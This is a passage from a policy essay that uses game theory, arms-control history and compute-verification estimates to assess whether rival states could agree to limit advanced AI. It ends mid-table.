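The second variable is clearer. A model that recognises objects in satellite images can help a farmer or a missile crew, and a foreign observer who sees only the data centre cannot tell which. AI therefore belongs mostly in the top row of the table, and its column depends partly on whether leaders believe attack has the advantage. Before 1914 most European leaders thought attack had a big advantage. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong, but the belief had already helped start the war.

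Nuclear weapons make this problem less severe. No defence can reliably stop them, but an attacker expects to be destroyed in return, so Jervis argues that they have much the same effect as an advantage for defence. A shield that protects cities would normally count as defensive, but between nuclear powers it is threatening because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. An AI system that could find every submarine or shoot down every missile would be threatening for the same reason.

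The political scientist James Fearon doubts that such a system is coming. He argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most valuable tasks, could not guarantee a disarming first strike or a perfect defence. His reasons are that nobody could test either one realistically and that the other side could use decoys, vary its routines and disconnect its systems from networks. His paper is one of five that Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the think tank RAND.

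If Fearon is right, a broken AI agreement would not threaten the survival of the United States, China or Russia, so each could accept some risk in making one. But a nuclear deterrent does not protect a country's companies from ruin or its power grid from hackers. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its missiles might attack first.

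### How quickly must a cheat be caught?

A repeated game can make the argument more exact. Suppose that two states agree to hold back on some kind of AI. In each period, say three months, a state receives:

- **R** if both keep the agreement
- **P** if both race
- **T** if it races secretly while the other holds back

Assume for now that T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each state values the next period at a fraction d of the present one. If a state cheats, its rival takes k periods to find out and then races in every period after that.

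Keeping the agreement for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The left side is the weight of everything that happens after the rival discovers the cheating. The right side compares what a cheater gains in each period before discovery (T − R) with what it loses in each period afterwards (T − P). As an example, we can set R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9.

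| Payoff from racing alone (T) | d^k must be at least | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | Six periods (0.9^6 = 0.53) |
| 20 | 0.89 | One period (0.9^1 = 0.90) |

If each period lasts three months, the two governments could tolerate a delay of a year and a half in the first case but only three months in the second. The leaders in that case believe that whoever wins the AI race wins nearly everything. Whether or not they are right, they need much faster detection than leaders who expect AI to bring an ordinary advantage. Impatience also shortens the delay that governments can tolerate. If a leader who expects to leave office soon values the next period at only 0.7 of this one, the longest tolerable delay is one period, even when T is 5.

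Suppose that racing alone is dangerous for the state that does it, because it might lose control of what it builds. If the expected loss is 18, racing alone is worth only 20 − 18 = 2, which is less than the 3 from restraint. Neither state would then want to cheat, even if cheating could never be detected, so restraint is self-enforcing. A smaller expected loss of 15 also helps, because it lowers T from 20 to 5 and raises the tolerable delay back to six periods. These calculations keep P at 1 for simplicity. If the danger also made mutual racing worse, cheating would be even less attractive.

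The danger turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like the Stag Hunt, where each government still has to believe that the other will hold back. A state that expects its rival to race may race too, because holding back would leave it behind without removing the danger that the rival creates.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a good deal:

- **Losing outright.** The model assumes that the victim can always retaliate. If a secret AI programme could win decisively before anyone noticed it, there would be no later period in which to punish the cheat.
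- **The victim's loss.** The formula contains nothing about how badly the honest state suffers during the delay. That loss may decide whether it signs at all.
- **Mistakes.** In the model nobody raises a false alarm. Real intelligence agencies do, and one wrong report could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.
- **Other players.** Each state acts as a single mind with one rival. In reality companies build the models, and a third country could catch up while the first two hold back.

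Most of these omissions make restraint harder than the formula suggests.

### Why not simply inspect everything?

If a rival notices cheating immediately, k is zero, the left side of the formula is 1, and restraint holds however big the prize is. A government can bring k close to zero by letting inspectors in. So why are agreements with thorough inspection so rare?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help an attacker. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other can monitor it, respond with war or its own arms build-up, or offer a deal.

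The deal needs enough monitoring to make detection likely and so deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. More monitoring is needed when a state could arm quickly or when success would be decisive, and less is safe when a site holds many other secrets. If the minimum needed to deter cheating is more than the maximum that is safe, no level of monitoring will work. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

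Iraq is a clear example of how inspections can threaten a government's security. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, yet it went on obstructing international inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The access that could have confirmed Iraq's compliance would also have shown coup plotters how to reach Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

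Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off. That may go too far, since some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. But the case shows that a state with no banned weapons can have good reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman also found the trade-off in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, those arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off cannot explain all of it.

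Rivals would probably need close inspection to trust an agreement limiting AI, because developers can copy a finished model in moments and the advantage it gives could be large. But they would probably accept only limited inspection. An inspector who watches a company train a model might learn techniques worth stealing, and one who tours a data centre might learn how to sabotage it. Some of the same machines may also serve the army or an intelligence agency.

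The trade-off also depends on how a country is governed. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a government that controls the press, since inspectors might uncover corruption or dissent that it hides from its own people. Where the press is free, much of what inspectors would find has already been published. By this reasoning, China has more to fear from inspectors than the United States does, and respecting rights at home can make it easier to cooperate with other countries. Coe and Vaynman predict that pairs of open states will reach agreements more readily, but they do not test this.

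Two suggested remedies are a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, and better sensors that work from outside the country. Either could make cheating detectable while revealing less about the state, if the technology is good enough and both sides trust it.

### Can anyone separate military AI from civilian AI?

Almost all military technologies have civilian counterparts, but some make arms control much harder than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) places technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper.

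Distinguishability affects how much inspectors need to see to verify an agreement. Integration affects how much else they will learn while looking, and therefore how much access a state can safely allow.

| | Few, specialised uses | Uses throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
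| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: no new agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". They classified 24 technologies and found only one agreement in that corner, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. They also put AI in the dead zone. Signs of military use are likely to be hidden in a system's code, and AI is spreading into so many products and weapons that inspecting the code could expose many other secrets. They expect these problems to defeat controls on military AI even after governments understand the technology better.

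Rivals could instead limit what states do with AI, since outsiders can observe actions more easily than capabilities. But a rival may learn of a violation only after the damage is done, and some behaviour is also hard to observe. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen concerns behaviour, but a foreign government would struggle to find out whether a human really made a particular military decision.

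Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI is less certain than the pattern they found in past cases. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth, partly because states have little reason to limit them. But they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind, so their prediction goes beyond the cases they tested. The dead zone also contains only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which states have never agreed to limit.

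A rule that treats military and civilian AI alike would avoid the problem of telling them apart. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, but at an absurdly high economic cost. A cap on the largest training runs would cost much less because it would affect only a few companies. However, it would do nothing about the military use of smaller models, so it would address fears about loss of control better than fears about autonomous weapons.

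Two years later the same two scholars proposed another solution in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Governments can make military AI distinguishable by running it on separate hardware and networks, or with a digital watermark. Deployment choices have had this effect before. In the 1960s American and Soviet military missiles stood on launch pads similar to those used for space rockets, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards for military AI and require outsiders to follow them to buy advanced systems. These measures would help honest governments reassure each other, but watermarks on declared systems are no evidence about undeclared ones, which a cheating government would leave unmarked.

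### Would shared danger make restraint easier?

Optimists think that the usual payoffs are wrong for advanced AI. *Coercive Cooperation* gives two powers a payoff of 95 each if they cooperate. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both race, each faces a gamble between 100 and −100. In this model, winning is barely better than cooperating because advanced AI could make both countries rich and secure.

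If these are payoffs per period and the race has even odds, then T = 100, R = 95 and P = 0. Restraint then needs d^k to be at least 0.05, so with d = 0.9 it holds for delays of up to 28 periods, or seven years. *Coercive Cooperation* argues that such agreements are lacking because leaders do not think mutual security is technically possible and so never seriously consider it. The essay proposes that AI itself could design strong defences and ways to check them, which would move the world from the worst cell of Jervis's table to the best. But the figure of 95 depends on defences that nobody has built, and the essay concedes in a footnote that it may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy.

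A more practical version of the argument starts from the danger of the race itself. In the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. If he is right, racing adds to the expected loss that made restraint self-enforcing in the game. Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how far their rival has got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Her argument holds only if the race is open, and the trade-off between transparency and security gives racing states strong reasons to keep it closed. Brundage's worry therefore seems more likely to be right.

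Sceptics reply that leaders hold back only if they believe in the danger. The expected loss of 18 could represent a 10% chance of losing 180 in a disaster. A leader who puts the chance of the same disaster at 1% subtracts only 1.8, which leaves racing alone worth 18.2, and restraint then survives a delay of just one period. Both leaders have to believe in the danger, and each has to know that the other does. Xi's call to keep AI under human control and Bessent's confidence in the American lead do not yet amount to a shared estimate of the danger.

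Persuading leaders that AI is dangerous can also backfire, because evidence that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous is also evidence that it is worth having. Believing that AI will be enormously powerful gives a leader a reason to race harder, unless the leader also believes that the country's own engineers might fail to control it, which is a reason to hold back. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, but he notes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

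Rivals can agree more easily on the danger of misuse by terrorists, because leaders can fear it even if they trust their own engineers. Fearon considers it a greater threat than war between the major powers, since AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. A government would also gain little from secretly breaking a promise to keep such help away from terrorists, so T would be close to R or even below it. The two governments should therefore find it easier to agree on safeguards against misuse than on limits to their own most capable models, and Bessent's focus on "non-state actors" fits this. But some of those safeguards involve monitoring what people ask AI systems to do, so the agreement that rivals can reach most easily could also threaten privacy.

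## What does the record of arms control show about when rivals agree?

Rivals have agreed to limit their weapons only slightly more often than states have gone to war with each other. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or one every 17 months worldwide. Even that count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states that got along fairly well. Agreements in which evenly matched enemies each gave up something they wanted must be rarer still.

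The famous cases are mostly successes, and many come from a few unusual years. Edelman (2021) writes in *Arms Control* that many specialists look back on 1988 to 1998 as a "golden era". Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and its predecessors produced a major treaty every few years for decades, then none for more than a quarter of a century. Failures get less attention. A world disarmament conference in the 1930s produced no limits on armies or air forces, and American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Ideas that officials dropped before proposing them leave almost no trace. Famous treaties are therefore better evidence of how an agreement can work than of how likely one is.

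Rivals can reach an agreement without wanting the same thing from it. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. Scholars argue over which is right, but governments usually pursue several at once, as Richard Nixon's administration did when it negotiated limits on missile defences in 1972.

### Keeping the bomb from others

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is part of the reason. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with nuclear power in return. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states have joined.

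Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the non-nuclear states. They measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras, and compare what they find with each country's accounts. At first they looked mainly at material that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work until the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. In 1997 the agency introduced stronger rules that give inspectors access to more sites in countries that accept them.

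The major powers gave up very little in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It bars them from giving nuclear weapons to other countries, but it does not cap their arsenals, and they accept inspections of their civilian plants only voluntarily. Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries, including their own allies, from getting the bomb. They also worked hard to enforce the treaty, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not.

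The NPT is still in force, though damaged. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider nonproliferation agreements the best precedent for AI. A few leading states would keep the most capable systems, agree on norms for using them, and share the economic benefits with everyone else. Cheating would matter less than in a deal between the leading states, because the tenth country to get a powerful weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. Tracking goods that cross borders is also less intrusive than watching what a rival does at home. But the arrangement would divide the world into haves and have-nots, and it would not stop the leading states from racing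 each other. It would be enough only if the dangers level off as the technology matures.

### Limiting American and Soviet missiles

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, with inspectors to check Soviet compliance. It was far ahead, so a freeze would have preserved its lead, and Moscow refused. Eight years later Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements that did not provide for inspectors.

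The first, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against such missiles to two sites in each country, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two governments checked compliance mainly by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what was being checked.

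Coe and Vaynman attribute the change between 1964 and 1972 to better satellites, which let each side count missile silos without the other's help. The Soviet Union also caught up in missile numbers over the same years, so the comparison cannot show how much each change mattered. SALT I left a large gap because it covered launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build a national missile defence.

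The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to verify the ban. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets.

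The second round succeeded with a narrower design. Each side could station inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. American engineers devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both governments accepted the remaining risk.

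By the middle of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors made several hundred visits over 13 years, until the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building large numbers of missiles that the United States was barred from having. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later the US military tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

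Third countries could undermine an AI agreement in the same way, even if both parties kept their word.

### The last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons

Barack Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host covered so that inspectors learned little about their design. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons.

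The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the deadline in February 2018, seven years after the treaty took effect. They gave up fairly little, since the treaty did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that such cuts were possible because an extra warhead is worth little to a country that can already destroy its attacker.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty could be extended only once, and the two governments had already done so. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits.

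A successor would have to deal with China. By most outside estimates, China has several hundred warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, including those waiting for dismantlement. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The declaration the three presidents issued in November 2026 contained no arms control commitments.

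### Two bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, so the United States had little left to give up. The treaty has no inspectors, and negotiators did not think anyone could check compliance reliably. Their governments signed anyway because they did not expect a violation to threaten their security.

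The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people to work on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The convention remains in force without inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories.

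The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, created an inspectorate in The Hague. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American, and inspectors monitored the destruction. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023. Inspectors also visit private chemical plants, under rules that let the owners protect trade secrets. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none has done so.

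Declared stockpiles may not include every weapon a country has. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Britain blamed Russian agents for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, a year after Russia reported that it had destroyed its stockpile. Still, the chemical treaty got rid of two enormous arsenals, whereas the biological treaty included no way to detect that the Soviet Union, one of its founders, was building a biological arsenal.

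### What the agreements had in common

Five conditions often come up in explanations of why rivals agree: rough parity between them, a weapon that has little value or is easy to replace, easy verification, a recent scare, and leaders who see a political benefit in agreeing. The table includes three failures as well as the treaties, because successes alone cannot show which conditions mattered. One failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and giving up its own bombs once controls were working.

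| Agreement or attempt | Parity | Low value or substitute | Cheap verification | Recent scare | Leaders' interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Missile freeze, 1964 (failed) | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
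| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–89 (failed) | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |

The grades are rough judgements, and nine cases are too few to prove much. But every agreement has a clear "yes" for either low value or easy verification, and the three failures have neither. This fits the trade-off between transparency and security. Rivals can limit weapons they care about when checking is easy, but they mostly limit weapons they can do without when it is difficult.

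A scare seems to do less to bring about agreement than people often assume. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the danger of nuclear war real to Cold War leaders, and that nothing comparable has happened since. Yet the missile freeze failed less than two years after the crisis, and three of the agreements had no recent scare behind them. Weisiger also doubts that near-accidents did much to change governments' minds. In 1983, for example, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for an attack. But Ronald Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were afraid of the United States, so the INF Treaty is rated as "partly" following a scare.

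The last column explains the least, because leaders who sign a treaty obviously have some interest in it. It is harder to explain where that interest comes from. Vaynman suggests that uncertainty about a rival's intentions can help create it. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If political upheaval in the rival country lowers that to 50%, a deal may be worth trying, provided it includes enough monitoring to detect cheating. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. The two countries signed the INF Treaty three months later.

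Upheaval can also have the opposite effect. Governments that used to trust each other informally may start to want written rules, but light measures such as exchanging reports will often satisfy them. In both cases, agreements become more likely when leaders begin to doubt what they believed about the other side.

### Have major powers ever limited a weapon they could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from the record that major powers have never clearly limited the development of a powerful weapon unless something else could do the same job. If they are right, an agreement to limit frontier AI would be the first of its kind.

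They have answers to the obvious counterexamples. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons served the same purpose better. British analysts thought germ weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent effect next to a hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but few people at the time thought such weapons would be useful. The treaty also limited deployment, which is easier to observe and reverse than development. They also say that the ABM Treaty limited the deployment of defences that would not have changed the balance of power, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

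The ABM Treaty is a better counterexample than this suggests. Besides limiting deployment, it banned the development and testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. American officials told the Senate that the ban on development applied only from field testing onward, because nobody could monitor work in laboratories. In 1985 Reagan's administration tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow more testing of space-based defences, and Congress resisted. For 30 years two rivals accepted limits on a technology that might have become decisive. But both had a substitute for missile defences, since each could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The defences of the time also worked badly, and the United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of its becoming fully operational.

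An older counterexample, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, may be stronger. The battleship was then the most powerful weapon at sea, and the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships, cap each new ship at 35,000 tons, and restrict the size of its guns. Britain and the United States cancelled larger ships they had already ordered. Most admirals did not yet believe that submarines and aircraft would replace the battleship, as they eventually did.

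Coe and Vaynman explain why the naval powers were willing to limit their fleets. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would reveal any serious cheating in time for the others to respond. The same governments failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain feared they would expose how small its stocks of war material had become. The naval limits lasted until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936.

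The naval treaty weakens the general claim that rivals won't limit something they value. They can do so if the limits keep them in roughly the same position relative to each other and they can see cheating early. The treaty capped battleships but left every navy with some, so it does not prove that states will give up a decisive weapon altogether.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that their list of treaties contains no precedent for verified limits on major powers. The list includes the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both with inspections. They say New START and its 1991 predecessor, START I, relied only on satellites and other national means of verification, but both allowed on-site inspections.

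Another difficulty is that "substitute" is a flexible word. After a successful treaty, a sceptic can usually find something else that did part of the same job. The INF Treaty left both countries with thousands of longer-range missiles, and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests left them with computer simulations. This makes the claim hard to disprove, but it still helps identify what a government would fall back on if it gave something up.

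Whether a government could do without frontier AI depends on what it wants the AI for. Nuclear weapons could replace the best models for deterring an invasion, but not for hacking, intelligence work or scientific research. A few more warheads make little difference, and it is unclear whether the same will ever be true of improvements in AI. If each improvement keeps bringing new advantages, neither government will reach a point where it has enough.

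### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments built nuclear weapons, so a government that signed a treaty controlled the people who had to obey it. Private companies build most frontier models, but this may be less of an obstacle to a treaty than it seems. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections of their own plants and then lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. Emery-Xu and colleagues think rivals would find it easier to accept checks on companies than on armies, but they do not expect governments to leave advanced AI to companies for long.

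Copying is a more serious problem. If a company deleted a model in front of inspectors, they could not know whether someone had kept a copy, whereas a missile was gone once they had watched a crew cut it up. Secrecy also matters more in cyber conflict, because a rival that sees a list of a country's hacking tools learns what to defend against. Bombs are no less effective after inspectors have counted them.

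AI also changes faster than any weapon in these treaties. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition model to a given standard was halving every six months. Suppose a treaty capped computing power and frontier models followed the same pattern. After three years, or six halvings, a developer could stay under the cap and still build a model that would have needed 64 times as much computing power when the treaty was signed. New START gave its parties seven years to reach their limits. An AI treaty would need a way to lower its cap without a new ratification each time, and legislatures might object to that.

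The last difference is how widely people use the technology. Many governments accepted nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or submarines. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use this comparison to reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". They argue that inspectors of a general-purpose model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it, which would reveal far more.

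The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer comparison for AI than the nuclear treaties. Like AI, biotechnology is mostly civilian and its dangerous products can copy themselves, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. The comparison is discouraging because a major power broke this convention on a larger scale than any other arms control treaty.

### Could chips play the role of uranium?

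Supporters of an AI treaty can reasonably reply that inspectors do not have to find every copy of a model. The NPT depends on controlling uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to count, rather than knowledge of how a bomb works. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but advanced AI also needs computing power, and the chips that provide it come from a few factories that depend on even fewer suppliers. Large data centres need so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find them.

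Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a proposal for an international ledger that records where each advanced chip is. The ledger could make it easier to enforce an agreement against the spread of AI, and harder for a major power to build a large secret data centre. It would also reveal less than an inspection of the models themselves, because it would track hardware and not the work people do with it.

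Chips are only partly comparable to uranium. Civilian reactor fuel usually has to be enriched much further before it can be used in a bomb, whereas the same chip can train a medical model or a weapons model without modification. Developers can also partly evade a limit on large clusters by using fewer chips for longer or spreading the work over several sites. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, so controls on chips would do little about models that already exist.

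Smuggling is also a problem. Renshaw and Hunnicutt mention reports in November 2026 that traders were diverting Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia, despite American export controls, which Beijing opposes. A shared ledger would have both governments' support and might work better, but it would have to start with an incomplete count. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when they try to establish how much plutonium a country made before they arrived.

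Chips therefore improve the chances of an agreement on very large training runs. They help much less with an agreement on military uses, which may need only modest computing power.

### Which conditions does AI meet in 2026?

**Parity** exists only on some measures. The United States has about five times as much of the world's largest AI supercomputing capacity as China, according to the UN panel. But Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the two countries to reach rough technological parity, and cite the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek. China's refusal to join nuclear talks suggests that it would not accept limits that froze an American lead, and Washington is unlikely to give up a lead without getting something in return. An agreement may therefore be easiest before either side pulls far ahead. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a cap that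 keeps rivals close together could make the race more intense, because either could win with one more advance made in secret.

**Low value or a ready substitute** is missing for frontier models. Both governments consider them essential to economic and military power.

**Easy verification** is possible for some aspects of AI. Satellites can find a large data centre, and governments could count most new chips. But nobody can easily confirm what a model is for, or that a government has no hidden copy of it.

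**The recent scare** over AI has been mild. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried American officials and Chinese experts in 2026, but no AI emergency has frightened two leaders at once, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

**Leaders' interest** exists but is limited. Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI safety and to keep humans involved in military decisions, which requires little of either. One obstacle to going further, according to Weisiger, is that a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions on other disputes. China could ask for something on Taiwan or chip exports. On Vaynman's theory, the change of control in Congress in January 2027 could help by making Beijing less certain about future American policy. But two governments that expect each other to cheat would still need close monitoring, the condition that is hardest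 to meet for AI.

A verified limit on frontier models therefore looks more like the three failures in the table than the six agreements, unless controls on chips make checking much easier. A promise to keep AI from helping terrorists build weapons looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because both governments could sign it without inspectors if they saw little to gain from cheating. But Western governments also thought in 1972 that there was little to gain from cheating on a germ weapons ban, and Soviet leaders disagreed.

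## Can compliance be checked without mass surveillance?

Checking compliance with an AI agreement can mean counting machines or watching people. Nuclear inspectors mostly track objects rather than people, because missiles and uranium are physical. Some of the AI activities that governments might want to limit happen in enormous data centres, but others happen on a researcher's laptop or in a chat window.

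### What would inspectors need to see?

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Where large groups of chips are, and enough about their work to tell a permitted job from a banned one |
| Chip stocks | Factory output, sales records, and a sample of the chips at their declared addresses |
| Release of models | Test results from before the release, and evidence that the released model is the one the developer tested |
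| Dangerous uses | What people ask models to do, and how the models answer |
| Research | What researchers are working on, and with whom |

Whatever the limit, inspectors must check that the chips they know about are being used as the owner declared, and that there are no large groups of chips they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cheat will exploit the weakest check. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres is therefore little use if a government can build another one in secret.

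Finding hidden sites is harder than monitoring known ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they concentrate on monitoring known chips. Finding hidden chips gets less attention, although it is the first task to become impossible as violations require less computing power.

### How visible is a large training run?

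Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the government. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the developer gets 40% of that in practice, a chip completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or roughly 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in that time would take about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw some 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes.

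The largest data centres are far bigger. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the Colossus 2 site had 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026. That is about 21 times the power in the example, so even with the same chips, the site could finish the run in under five days.

A 45-megawatt site is also easy to see. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it sits outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how a site's appearance from above changes with its size, measured in H100s, Nvidia chips about as fast as the one in the example.

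| Chips | Power | What a satellite can see |
|---|---|---|
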